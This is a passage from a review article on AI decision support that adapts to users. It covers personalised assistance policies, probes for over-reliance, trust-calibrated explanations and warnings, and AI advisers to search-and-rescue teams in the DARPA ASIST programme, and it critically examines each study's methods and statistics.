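The step size α is small, and γ sets how much future rewards count. γ was 0 for accuracy and 0.99 for learning. With γ at 0, each value moves towards the average accuracy people achieved with that help in that state. For example, if people in some state were right 35% of the time with a recommendation and 60% without help, the accuracy policy would give no help there. After 200 passes through the data, the policy picks the kind of help with the highest value in each state. The table of values does not change when a new user arrives.

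The 3,408 recorded answers cover 256 combinations of state and help, or about 13 answers per combination. An accuracy rate estimated from 13 answers has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so some of the policy's choices are probably due to chance.

The policies for accuracy were similar for both groups. They mostly showed a recommendation with an explanation when the AI was right, and withheld it when the AI was wrong. For people low in need for cognition, help on request also worked well when the AI was wrong, probably because they asked for it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in need for cognition.

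The policies for learning differed more between the two groups. They used explanations alone and help on request more often for people low in need for cognition, whereas recommendations with explanations often suited people high in it. To check whether need for cognition caused these differences, the researchers shuffled participants' scores 1,000 times and trained new policies each time. Differences as large as the real ones appeared in 0.2% of the shuffles for the learning policies, but in 10% for the accuracy policies.

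### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the policies on new participants in two experiments. In the first, with 316 people, both groups made more accurate decisions with their accuracy policy than when they got a recommendation and explanation every time. In the second, with 964 people, the accuracy policies again led to more accurate decisions than giving a recommendation and explanation every time, and also beat randomly chosen help. One group in each experiment outperformed the AI alone, the high group in the first (75% correct versus the AI's 71%) and the low group in the second (77% versus 73%).

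However, the researchers gave the accuracy policy information about when the AI was wrong. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes the system as accounting for how confident the AI is, but in these experiments "uncertain" meant wrong. With only two options, a system with this information could switch to the other option whenever its recommendation was wrong and always be right. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that giving the policy this information is unrealistic. A real system would have to estimate when it was wrong, and would sometimes hide good advice and show bad advice.

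The experiments also do not show that matching the help to people's need for cognition improved accuracy, because nobody received the other group's policy and no condition used a single adaptive policy for everyone. The two accuracy policies were so similar that most of the gain probably came from hiding wrong recommendations, which would have helped either group.

The results for learning were mostly null. In the first experiment, neither group learned significantly more with the learning policy than with constant recommendations. The low group learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy, but the high group did not. In the second experiment, the overall comparison showed no significant differences in learning among the six policies for either group. A moderate benefit is still possible. For the low group, the learning policy's estimated advantage over constant recommendations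 was 0.19 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.15 to 0.54. The researchers suspect that they left too little time for learning, since they cut the assisted questions from seven per topic to five.

In a separate comparison, people low in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but with explanations alone they also made more errors when the AI was wrong. Both results only just reached significance (*p* = 0.04). If they hold up, a misleading explanation can persuade even people who have considered it carefully.

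### Using probe questions to find over-reliance

A questionnaire measures how someone generally likes to think, which may differ from how they treat one AI on one task. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) used logic puzzles and found that a person's over-reliance on AI stayed stable during a session but was only marginally correlated with need for cognition and other personality traits. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured over-reliance directly.

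Participants had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by solving logic puzzles. In some puzzles, called probes, the researchers deliberately made the AI's advice wrong. In an experiment with 147 people, two probes were enough to tell over-reliers from other participants with 92% accuracy. Adding response times and personality scores did not improve this. Easy puzzles made better probes, because even careful people may follow wrong advice on hard ones. The 92% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers checked it against over-reliance during the first ten minutes, which seems to have included the probes.

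The policy for over-reliers showed a recommendation when the AI was certain and nothing when it was uncertain. Everyone else always saw a recommendation, though on easy puzzles with a certain AI they had to answer first. "Uncertain" again meant that the advice was wrong. The researchers then tested these policies with 526 people. The table shows people's accuracy minus the AI's, in percentage points:

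| Help received | Over-reliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own group's policy | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| The other group's policy | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| A recommendation every time | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random help | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Personalising the help benefited over-reliers but made no significant difference to the others or to the overall average. The results also suggest that a simpler design, giving everyone the over-reliers' policy, would have worked at least as well. That policy gave +3 for over-reliers and +8 for the others, compared with +5 for the others under their own policy. The difference between +5 and +8 could be chance, but the experiment gives no reason to show careful people advice that is probably wrong.

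### Learning from each answer

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces Modiste, a program that starts with no information about the user and learns which help to give without questionnaires or probes. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries different options and gradually favours those that have worked in similar circumstances. Its initial estimate is a 50% error rate for every kind of help. After each answer, it records the question, the help and whether the person was right. For each new question, the more successful version of Modiste finds the most similar earlier ones and chooses the help that led to the fewest errors on them, while still giving some preference to options it has seldom tried.

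Thirty people used Modiste or a comparison policy to identify animals in 100 images. They could get a model's prediction, a summary of other people's labels, or no help. The researchers had corrupted different images for each source, so the best kind of help depended on the animal. By the last ten images, the better version of Modiste led to fewer errors than any fixed kind of help or a majority-vote policy based on earlier users. But each condition had only five people. The researchers had also built the same differences into everyone's images, so the result mainly shows that Modiste learned which help suited each animal, and is weaker evidence that it learned which suited each person.

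Another 50 people answered 60 knowledge questions with or without answers from an early GPT-3.5 model. Most did better with the model's answers, so Modiste only did as well as always showing them. Modiste did learn to withhold the answers from some people who were good at mathematics, the model's weak subject.

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses a similar algorithm to signal whose opinion to trust. For each case, the algorithm estimates the best answer from the facts and the opinions of the person and the AI, then marks the opinions that match that answer as trustworthy. The researchers tested it by replaying data from earlier experiments. On diagnoses from colonoscopy videos, about 96% of its answers were correct, compared with 85% for doctors using AI. However, the data contain about 17 diagnoses for each lesion, so the algorithm may have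 benefited from earlier diagnoses of the same lesion.

The best version of the algorithm was different for each dataset, and choosing the wrong one could lower accuracy. On one set of speed-dating predictions, a version based on decision trees was right 40% of the time, while people using AI were right 64% of the time. No live users have tried the signal. Users would also have to decide how far to trust it, as they already do with the AI's advice.

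The four approaches need different information about the user:

| Approach | What it must know about the person | When it learns this |
|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues' 2024 policy | Need for cognition and knowledge of the task | Before giving help, with the knowledge score updated during the task |
| Swaroop and colleagues' probes | Whether they tend to accept wrong advice | After two probes, or about 6 minutes |
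| Bhatt and colleagues' Modiste | How often they make errors with each kind of help on similar questions | After every answer, starting from nothing |
| Henrique and Santos's signal | Their opinion on the current case, and sometimes their confidence and expertise | Before each decision, without building a lasting profile |

All of these methods except the probes need the correct answer soon after each decision. That is easy to arrange in a quiz, but a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. Buçinca and colleagues warn that employers could use stored scores for skill or motivation to discriminate against workers, and argue that users should decide what the system may track.

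### When trust has shifted

A policy fitted to past behaviour can fail if people start behaving differently. The 2024 policy and the probe-based one both have this weakness because neither accounts for the person's current trust. A user who checked every recommendation in the first few minutes may stop checking after a long run of good ones, but the policy will still treat them as careful.

Swaroop and colleagues found evidence of a related problem in their own experiments. They had designed their policy using data from people who received a random mix of help. In their first experiment, participants also received random help for ten minutes before the policy began. Those who were not over-reliers learned to check the AI's advice, and in the second half they accepted 22% of wrong recommendations. In the second experiment, the policy began after about six minutes, and participants who were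 not over-reliers accepted 41% of wrong recommendations, compared with 18% among those who continued to receive random help. The policy showed this group wrong advice because earlier users had checked it, but introducing the policy so soon seems to have kept many of them from learning to check. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it needs a direct test.

A policy can also change people's trust by hiding errors. Suppose an AI is right 75 times in 100, and the policy hides 20 of its 25 errors. Users then see 80 recommendations, of which 75 (94%) are right. They may reasonably come to trust what they see, and so be less prepared for the five errors that remain. Too little trust is also a problem. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) found that a learned policy for disclosing information helped more when people followed the advice.

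The objection applies more to some parts of these policies than to others. People cannot follow advice they never see, so hiding advice that is probably wrong should help however much they trust the AI. Counting on someone to check a recommendation, ask for help or study an explanation is riskier, because those habits can change.

Learning from every answer only partly solves the problem, because Modiste gives old answers the same weight as new ones. If someone made errors on 20% of 40 similar questions and then on 50% of the next 10, an average over all 50 would put their error rate at only 26%. Giving recent answers more weight would make the estimate respond faster but also make it noisier.

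Another solution is to track trust, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does by forcing a pause when trust is high. Biswas and colleagues also argue for models that change over time and allow for differences between people. Adding trust to the 2024 policy, as either low or high, would double its states to 128. The existing data would then have fewer than seven answers for each combination of state and type of help, so the researchers would have to collect data from many more people and measure their trust as they worked.

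## Explanations that change with the user's current trust

An agent can also follow a simple rule and change what it shows someone who seems to trust it too much or too little. This does not require a policy learned from thousands of recorded answers, but the agent still has to find out how much the person currently trusts it. Researchers have tried inferring this from people's choices and asking people about their trust after every decision.

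### A warning for people who keep choosing the automation

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada inferred people's trust from their choices. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes at up to 22 checkpoints. At each one, they could press "Auto" to let the drone inspect the road or "Manual" to inspect a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but a thunderstorm after six checkpoints cut its accuracy to 50%. People inspecting manually were still right about 86% of the time. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout.

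The program diagnosed over-trust when two conditions held:

- The person thinks the drone is better at the task than they are.
- The person is actually better at it than the drone.

Pressing "Auto" counted as evidence of the first condition. The second held during the storm because the experimenters had set the drone's accuracy below what people could manage. If someone pressed "Auto" in the storm, and had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints, the program gave a warning. Different groups got different warnings, and one group got none:

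| Warning | Chose "Manual" in good weather | Chose "Manual" in the storm | Accuracy in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People who got no warning hardly changed their behaviour, although they could see the storm and the indicator. The written message worked best, perhaps because it was the only warning that mentioned the choice. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who got the message were significantly better at telling potholes from clear road than people who got no warning. Even so, the message recovered less than half of the 26 points that people could have gained by inspecting everything by hand.

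Okamura and Yamada analysed only 116 of their 194 recruits, because the other 78 flew off course and ran out of time. Pressing "Auto" is also an imperfect sign of over-trust, because some people may have pressed it just to finish in time. The researchers estimated that inspecting all 22 checkpoints by hand would have taken 550 seconds, and the time limit was 510. They suggest allowing for such motives by multiplying the person's ability by a factor below 1, but a designer would have to find the right factor for each task.

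*Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020), a doctoral dissertation, reports two further experiments. In one, 70 people inspected potholes while the weather changed twice, and the written message also appeared when they kept working by hand in good weather. When a storm followed good weather, people who could get warnings chose "Manual" 50% of the time, compared with 28% for those who could not. When good weather followed a storm, the figures were 22% and 32%, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that warnings correct under-trust is therefore weaker than the evidence that they correct over-trust. Under-trust also did little harm here, because in good weather the drone was only slightly more accurate than people (88% against 83%).

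In the other experiment, 32 people guided a drone along a 10-kilometre course and could take over from the autopilot at any time. The program estimated their reliance from the previous 12 seconds of control. Without warnings, the drone strayed an average of 3.5 metres from the centre line, more than with the autopilot alone (2.7 metres) or people steering alone (3.1 metres). With warnings, it strayed 2.4 metres (*p* = 0.06).

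### Asking about trust after every problem

A choice between "Auto" and "Manual" does not show how strongly someone trusts the drone. Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason therefore asked people directly in *Adjust for Trust*, a March 2026 conference paper. Each participant solved 30 problems with a simulated assistant. For each problem, they gave their own answer, saw the assistant's answer and its stated confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

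Laypeople with at least an undergraduate degree answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. On their own, the laypeople were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. The assistant was right 71% of the time, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy. Another group of laypeople had an overconfident assistant that was right 64% of the time.

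The researchers first checked whether a trust rating predicts what someone does on the next problem, using only problems where the person and the assistant initially disagreed. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These doctors were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, even when they trusted the assistant.

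Across the three settings, the correlation between trust and how often people switched to the assistant's answer was 0.80 to 0.95. However, these correlations use averages of all the decisions made at each trust level. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so a single rating will predict one person's next decision much less accurately. The averages also mix people who always trust the assistant with people whose trust has just risen, so they are only partial evidence that a change in someone's trust changes their behaviour.

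### Explanations for doubtful and trusting users

Based on these results, Srinivasan and Thomason gave the assistant a fixed rule:

| Trust rating after the previous problem | What the assistant adds to its next answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | An explanation supporting the answer |
| 5 to 8 | Nothing |
| 9 or 10 | Reasons the answer might be wrong, or a 10-second pause |

The language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations in advance. A supporting explanation made a convincing case for the assistant's answer, whether it was right or wrong. A counter-explanation kept the answer but added one or two reasons to doubt it. For example, one question was why water dissolves salts so well, and the correct answer was its strong polarity. The counter-explanation kept that answer but added that low pH could also make some salts more soluble. Trusting users therefore saw reasons to doubt correct answers as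 well as incorrect ones.

The researchers tested each kind of explanation separately, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each group. The table compares the adaptive groups with people who got no explanations, counting only disagreements at the relevant level of trust. The ranges cover the three settings:

| Measure | Supporting explanations at low trust | Counter-explanations at high trust |
|---|---|---|
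| Under-reliance | 13–31% lower | – |
| Over-reliance | – | 10–23% lower |
| Sum of the two rates | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

The sum of the two rates is the most informative measure. Someone who switches at random will score 100% no matter how often they switch, because any drop in one rate raises the other by the same amount. A lower sum therefore means that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than simply relying on advice more or less often.

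Showing explanations all the time worked less well than adapting them to the user's trust. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate overall. They also increased under-reliance among laypeople with low trust whose assistant stated its confidence correctly. Constant counter-explanations helped less than adaptive ones, and with the overconfident assistant, users with high trust did worse with them than with no explanation.

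When their trust was low, people in the adaptive and constant groups saw the same kind of explanation, so any difference between the groups must come from what they had seen earlier or from which people had low trust in each group. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see an explanation every time see many misleading ones and stop believing them. This is plausible because the assistant was wrong in roughly 30% of problems, and GPT-4o's explanations supported the wrong answers too.

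Anyone who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so that they would read it. No group had the same wait at low trust without an explanation, so some of the benefit may have come from the delay.

The researchers next combined the two kinds of explanation in one session, using the assistant whose confidence was accurate. Among both laypeople and doctors, the combination gave the highest accuracy and the lowest sum of the two error rates. The benefits at low and high trust were similar to those of each explanation alone, so the two explanations did not seem to interfere with each other.

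### The pause and the "AI is thinking" message

Another experiment with laypeople changed only the timing. When trust was above 8, people saw the assistant's answer but had to wait 10 seconds before making their final decision. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy. The delay was like the compulsory one in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, but applied only when trust was high.

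When a user's trust was below 5, the assistant displayed "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before answering. Srinivasan and Thomason expected the apparent effort to make doubtful users take the answer more seriously, but the message did not improve accuracy or noticeably reduce inappropriate reliance.

This seems to conflict with *Watching AI Think* (2026), in which chatbot users took visible thinking time as a sign of effort. Users of a chatbot that offered expert help said they trusted it more and were more willing to accept its suggestions. But people can report more trust without making better decisions. The participants in *Adjust for Trust* also learned after every problem whether the assistant had been right, which was much better evidence of its ability than a delay. The assistant's message did nothing to help them judge the next answer. It was also untrue, since the assistant did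 no extra reasoning. Whether a designer may influence people in this way is a separate question.

The two delays also differed in timing. During the successful pause, people could already see the advice and think about it, whereas the message made them wait before they saw any advice. A fairer test of delay at low trust would show the advice first.

### A test with a real language model

The researchers could control how often the simulated assistant was right, but its answers to similar questions could contradict each other. So the researchers repeated the science task with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, and two groups of 30 people. For each question, the model produced ten chains of reasoning. Its answer was the one that most chains reached, and its confidence was the share that reached it.

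If trust was low, the assistant showed one of the chains that supported its answer. If trust was high, it showed one that had reached the other answer. These were the results for disagreements at low or high trust:

| Measure | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
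| Sum of the two rates, low and high trust together | 83.5% | 68.2% |

Without adaptation, people were only a little better than random at deciding when to switch. Adaptation improved their decisions, but about a third were still wrong.

Unlike in the earlier experiments, trusting users here saw a counter-explanation only when the model's ten chains disagreed, because otherwise there was no opposing argument to show. The model was more likely to be wrong when its chains disagreed, so some of the improvement may come from adapting to the model's uncertainty as well as to the user's trust.

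Srinivasan and Thomason do not report a significance test for this comparison. If each group made 150 of these decisions, the 9.4-point gain would have a standard error of at least 5.5 points, and in practice a larger one, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. On its own, the test with a real model is encouraging but inconclusive.

### Who is in the low-trust group

The results from the simulated assistant are firmer, but they also depend on few people. The low-trust comparison included no decisions from doctors whose trust never fell below 5, and many from any doctor who was always doubtful. Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the analysis by calculating error rates for each person and then averaging them, keeping only people with at least three relevant decisions. The pattern was similar, but at low and high trust most conditions had fewer than 10 people for each error rate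 and fewer than 5 for the sum of the two rates.

A more basic problem is that the comparisons select decisions by trust ratings, and the explanations may have changed those ratings. The experiment assigns people to groups at random, but the people who still have low trust on problem 20 are no longer a random selection.

For example, suppose each group has ten users with low trust. Five are open and reject 40% of right advice, and the other five are stubborn and reject 80%. Without explanations, they all keep their low trust, and their average under-reliance is 60%. Suppose that explanations change nobody's decisions but raise the stubborn users' trust ratings above 4 for half the session. Those users then contribute only half as many low-trust decisions, and the average falls to 53%. The explanations appear to reduce under-reliance by 7 points, although the users' decisions are the same.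 If the open users' ratings rose instead, the average would be 67%, and the explanations would appear to increase under-reliance.

The published figures are not enough to determine the direction or size of this bias. One remedy is to compare the groups only on each person's first decision at low trust, since both groups have had the same treatment until then. Another is to decide at random, each time someone's trust becomes extreme, whether to show the explanation.

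Comparing all disagreements, whatever the person's trust, also avoids most of the selection problem. In this comparison, the adaptive supporting explanations improved accuracy and reduced inappropriate reliance in all three settings, and the counter-explanations did so in almost all cases. This is good evidence that selection does not account for the whole effect. The effects were smaller, though, as expected when most decisions got no explanation. The researchers did not test them for significance, reasoning that the assistant behaved identically in both groups whenever trust was not extreme.

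### When high trust is deserved

The rule gives a reason for doubt to anyone who rates their trust at 9, no matter how good the assistant is. In the science task, high trust was usually too high. If the assistant is right 71% of the time, the user is right 67% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the assistant is right in only about 55% of their disagreements. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, that figure rises to about 90%, and a trust rating of 9 is about right.

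Suppose a counter-explanation makes people reject 20 percentage points more of the wrong advice and 10 points more of the right advice. Over 100 disagreements, the effect depends on the assistant:

| Assistant's accuracy | Errors avoided | Good advice lost | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 9 | 5.5 | +3.5 |
| 95% | 2 | 9 | −7 |

At the same level of trust, the same intervention helps when the assistant is the weaker one and harms when it is the stronger one. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user, and suggest comparing trust with trustworthiness instead. The pothole program made such a comparison, though it estimated trust crudely. It warned people against the drone only when the drone was worse than they were.

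In *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) improved on the pothole rule, which they criticized for counting only a person's mistaken choices and ignoring details such as which tasks the person has seen the AI fail at. Their program, Pred-RC, uses a neural network to predict from a person's whole history whether they will hand the next task to the AI. It predicts what the person will do both with and without seeing the AI's confidence, then compares both predictions with the AI's chance of success.

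For example, suppose the AI has a 30% chance of getting a task right. The person has a 70% chance of handing the task over without seeing the AI's confidence figure, and a 40% chance after seeing it. Showing the figure reduces the gap between the person's chance of handing over the task and the AI's chance of success from 40 points to 10, so the program shows it. If the person had only a 30% chance of handing over the task without the figure, there would be no gap to reduce, so the program wouldn't show it.

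The network predicted 81.6% of people's choices correctly in a task where they read distorted text with an AI's help. In a test with 52 new participants, showing the confidence figure less often had little effect on how well people divided the work. Among earlier participants who saw it at random, choices got worse as it appeared less often. The two groups were recruited separately, so differences between them may have affected the comparison.

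Pred-RC's target is not ideal either. If the AI has a 70% chance of success and the person 60%, the person should hand over the task every time, but Pred-RC aims for 70% of the time. This probably mattered little in the experiment, because most of the AI's estimated chances of success were close to 0 or 100%.

### Estimating trust without asking

Outside an experiment, few people will rate their trust after every answer, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of each session. They developed five methods using data from 45 sessions and tested them on another 30.

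One method keeps a running score. After each problem it calculates

New score = *r* × outcome + (1 − *r*) × old score

where the outcome is 1 if the assistant was right and −1 if it was wrong, and *r* sets how much the latest result counts. With *r* at 0.2, a failure would lower a score of 0.5 to 0.2. The other methods use similar information:

| Basis of the estimate | Correlation with reported trust | F1 for high trust | F1 for low trust |
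|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's accuracy on the last five problems | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Assistant's accuracy minus the user's | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Running score | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Running score weighted by the assistant's confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Regression that predicts each change in trust | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

F1 measures how well a method finds a particular kind of case. It combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the method flags:

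F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect method has an F1 score of 1. Suppose trust is high at 20 of 100 moments, and a method flags 20 moments, 10 of them correctly. Precision and recall are both 50%, so F1 is 0.5. An assistant using this method would miss half of the moments when it should intervene, and half of its interventions would come at the wrong time. None of the five methods scored above 0.5. Flagging every moment in this example would score 0.33.

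The weak results are unsurprising given how much people differ. All five methods use only the assistant's confidence and its record of right and wrong answers, so two users with the same history get the same trust estimate, even if one started with a trust rating of 3 and the other with 8. Guo and Yang addressed this in their model of trust in a threat detector by asking users for a few ratings at the start, an approach Srinivasan and Thomason did not test. Asking for ratings also seems to do little harm. In Srinivasan and Thomason's science task, people who rated their trust after every problem got 61.9% of final decisions right, compared with 60.2% for people who were never asked.

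Agents could also use sensors to estimate trust. *PPTP* (2025) predicted people's trust in a robot teammate from muscle activity, skin conductance and heart signals, together with the team's performance. Its F1 was 0.76, compared with 0.64 from performance alone. But the experimenters varied trust by changing the task's difficulty, and mental workload changed in the same direction as trust, so the sensors may have been measuring effort. F1 also depends on how common each category is, so the 0.76 is not directly comparable with the figures in the table.

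### Giving everyone the same warning

If trust is hard to estimate, a designer might prefer to warn every user. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* with 500 US adults and health questions. One group saw only the usual short disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. Four other groups first read a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example of a bad answer. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, and two of these four groups also read how language models work and why this leads to errors. Everyone then looked at the same five scripted health conversations.

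The cards lowered average trust in language models for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. Explaining the causes of errors had no significant effect. People's confidence in deciding when to use a language model was slightly lower with the cards (3.85 against 3.97), though the researchers had hoped it would rise. This difference could be due to chance.

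The same warning cards had the largest effect on people who knew least about AI. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, these people trusted the AI most and were most confident about when to rely on it. The estimates imply that the cards lowered trust by about 0.7 points among people who got both of two knowledge questions wrong, but by only about 0.1 among those who got both right. A uniform warning can therefore lower trust most among the people who trust AI most, which is part of what an adaptive warning is meant to do, without estimating anyone's trust.

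Its effect on confidence was less helpful. By the same calculation, confidence fell by about 0.6 points among people who got both questions wrong and rose by about 0.3 among those who got both right. It also fell among people low in need for cognition. Zhou and colleagues tested at least ten such interactions, and only the link between AI knowledge and confidence would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

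Confidence may not have risen because many participants commented that they should check important information, but few mentioned what they would check or how. The cards lowered people's preference for language models over web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition. They made no clear difference for emotional companionship, where people preferred language models with or without the warning.

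Zhou and colleagues measured only attitudes. Participants did not have to decide whether to accept correct or incorrect advice, so lower trust could mean that they would catch more errors or that they would ignore more good answers. The experiment also had no group whose warning cards depended on their trust. A direct comparison would always show the cards to some users, and show them to others only when their trust exceeded the model's accuracy on the current question. Researchers would then count how much correct and incorrect advice each group accepted.

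## Advisers that model each member of a search-and-rescue team

The agents described so far each modelled one person, but an adviser to a team has to model several people at once and track what each knows about the others. Researchers tried to build such advisers in Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency.

The advisers were meant to have something like a theory of mind, the human ability to infer what other people know, believe or intend. A classic test of this ability in children uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to her own box. A child with a developed theory of mind expects Sally to look in the basket when she returns, because she did not see the marble move. Artificial theory of mind is a program's ability to draw such inferences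 about a particular person and act on them.

### The rescue missions

ASIST's Study 3 took place in a version of the video game Minecraft. Teams of three searched a partly collapsed building for injured people, treated them and carried them to the right evacuation point for their injuries. The medic could diagnose injuries, the engineer could clear rubble, and the transporter moved fastest and could detect whether a room held victims. Stabilizing a critically injured victim took two players. Players could leave marker blocks, which appeared on a shared map. Each team completed two 17-minute missions.

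Six research groups each built an adviser. As Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, the advisers received data on every action and each player's field of view, but not on the locations of undiscovered victims. Before the missions, players took tests of gaming experience, sense of direction and the ability to read emotions from people's eyes, and the advisers could use the results. The advisers sent text messages to one, two or all three players, who could not reply.

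*TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, 2026) analysed 111 teams from the study. Each AI adviser worked with 14 teams, a human adviser worked with 13, and another 14 had no adviser.

### From a player's actions to a message

The University of Southern California's adviser used decision-theoretic reasoning. Such programs typically represent people's mental states as probabilities and update them with Bayes' rule, much as the table-clearing robot estimated trust. The example below, with invented numbers, shows how such an adviser could arrive at a message that players in Study 3 received.

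Suppose the adviser starts with a 70% belief that the medic treats critical victims first, and a 30% belief that the medic takes whichever victim is nearest. The medic then walks past a critical victim to treat someone with a lesser injury. A medic who puts critical victims first would do this 10% of the time, and one who takes the nearest victim would do it 60% of the time. The adviser's belief in the second explanation rises to 72%:

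P(nearest first, given the action) = (0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.72

If the medic does the same thing again, it rises to 94%. The adviser now has a reason to tell a teammate to coordinate with the medic, "who appears to be prioritizing next victim regardless of severity".

The estimate could still be wrong. The medic may have passed the critical victims because no teammate was close enough to help. A program that compares only two explanations will assign more and more probability to one of them, even if neither is correct.

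Advisers also have to estimate what players know. Suppose the player in green marks a victim, carries the victim away and leaves the marker behind. A teammate who sees only the marker will believe the victim is still there and go to the wrong place. In one message in Study 3, the adviser noted that Green had not removed any markers and suggested asking Green to do so. An adviser could produce this message by inferring a teammate's false belief, but it could also just count the markers Green had removed.

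### Which messages went with higher scores

Williams and colleagues sorted the advisers' messages into 14 categories. They then compared the mix of messages each team received in its second mission with the team's score:

| Type of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation of the type's share with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Five stabilized victims need transport | 3% | +0.32 |
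| Mission status | Three minutes are left | 7% | +0.25 |
| Motivation | "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" | 30% | −0.24 |
| Statement about a player's mind | "It seems you need some help" | 14% | −0.08 |

The last row comes from a companion paper, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions*. The correlations are modest. The share of information-sharing messages accounts for about 10% of the variation in score, and the share of motivational messages for about 6%. The two correlations also overlap, because an adviser that sends a larger share of motivational messages sends a smaller share of everything else.

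Several things could explain why encouragement was associated with lower scores. The most common motivational message, shown in the table, contained no information about the players' own mission. One team received it 38 times in 15 minutes, along with 11 copies of "Great job adapting your behavior!", or about one message every 18 seconds. Williams and colleagues suggest that players found such messages distracting or irrelevant. Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, add that impersonal praise may have annoyed people and made them try less hard. Neither analysis separates generic praise from praise for something the team had just done.

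Causation could also run in the other direction, because advisers chose their messages partly in response to how the team was playing. Among teams with the Southern California adviser, those that received a larger share of reminders about markers placed fewer markers (a correlation of −0.60). Bendell and colleagues write that these reminders led to less use of markers. A simpler explanation is that the adviser had more reason to remind teams that neglected markers.

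The same problem affects statements about a player's mind. Teams that received more of these statements scored lower (a correlation of −0.29), but a player who seems to need help is probably on a team that is already doing badly. The correlation almost disappears when the researchers use such statements' share of all messages instead of their number.

Advisers also differed in style, and some sent no encouragement at all, so the overall correlation may partly reflect other differences between them. When Bendell and colleagues analysed each adviser separately to avoid this problem, encouragement was still correlated with lower scores for one adviser and fewer critical rescues for another. But each of these correlations is based on about 14 teams, and the researchers warn that their lenient threshold makes false positives more likely. If they had tested all 14 categories against six outcomes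 for six advisers, about 25 of the 504 correlations would have passed by chance. They tested only some of the categories and report 20 correlations that passed.

To find out whether encouragement does harm, an adviser would have to send or withhold it at random.

### Teams with and without an adviser

Comparing teams with and without an adviser avoids the problem of struggling teams attracting certain messages, but only if the teams were equally good to begin with. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues argue that the teams without an adviser were stronger. They sorted the missions into eight groups by the words players used, and the groups' average scores ranged from 421 to 635. The three highest-scoring groups included 16 of the 28 missions without an adviser (57%) and 72 of the 168 with an AI adviser (43%).

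That conclusion does not follow from the data. The words come from the missions, when the advisers were already sending messages, and the same analysis found that all six AI advisers changed how teams' conversations developed. The missions without an adviser may look better because the teams were stronger or because the advice did harm. With only 14 teams, chance is also a plausible explanation. The tests players took before their first mission would be a fairer measure of how good the teams were.

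The Southern California adviser had the best record for improving teams' conversations. Teams moved to a better group after 26 of its 80 messages and to a worse one after 16. But this difference could be due to chance, and the adviser's teams had more room to improve, because 13 of their 28 missions were in the three worst groups.

### Which teams liked their adviser

ASIST's Study 4 gave teams a different task, bomb disposal, and two new advisers. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) used the study's data to examine which teams thought well of their adviser. The researchers rated each player's potential for taskwork, based on sense of direction and gaming experience, and for teamwork, based on sociability, attitudes to working in groups and ability to read emotions from people's eyes. A team's profile consisted of the ratings that at least two of its three members shared.

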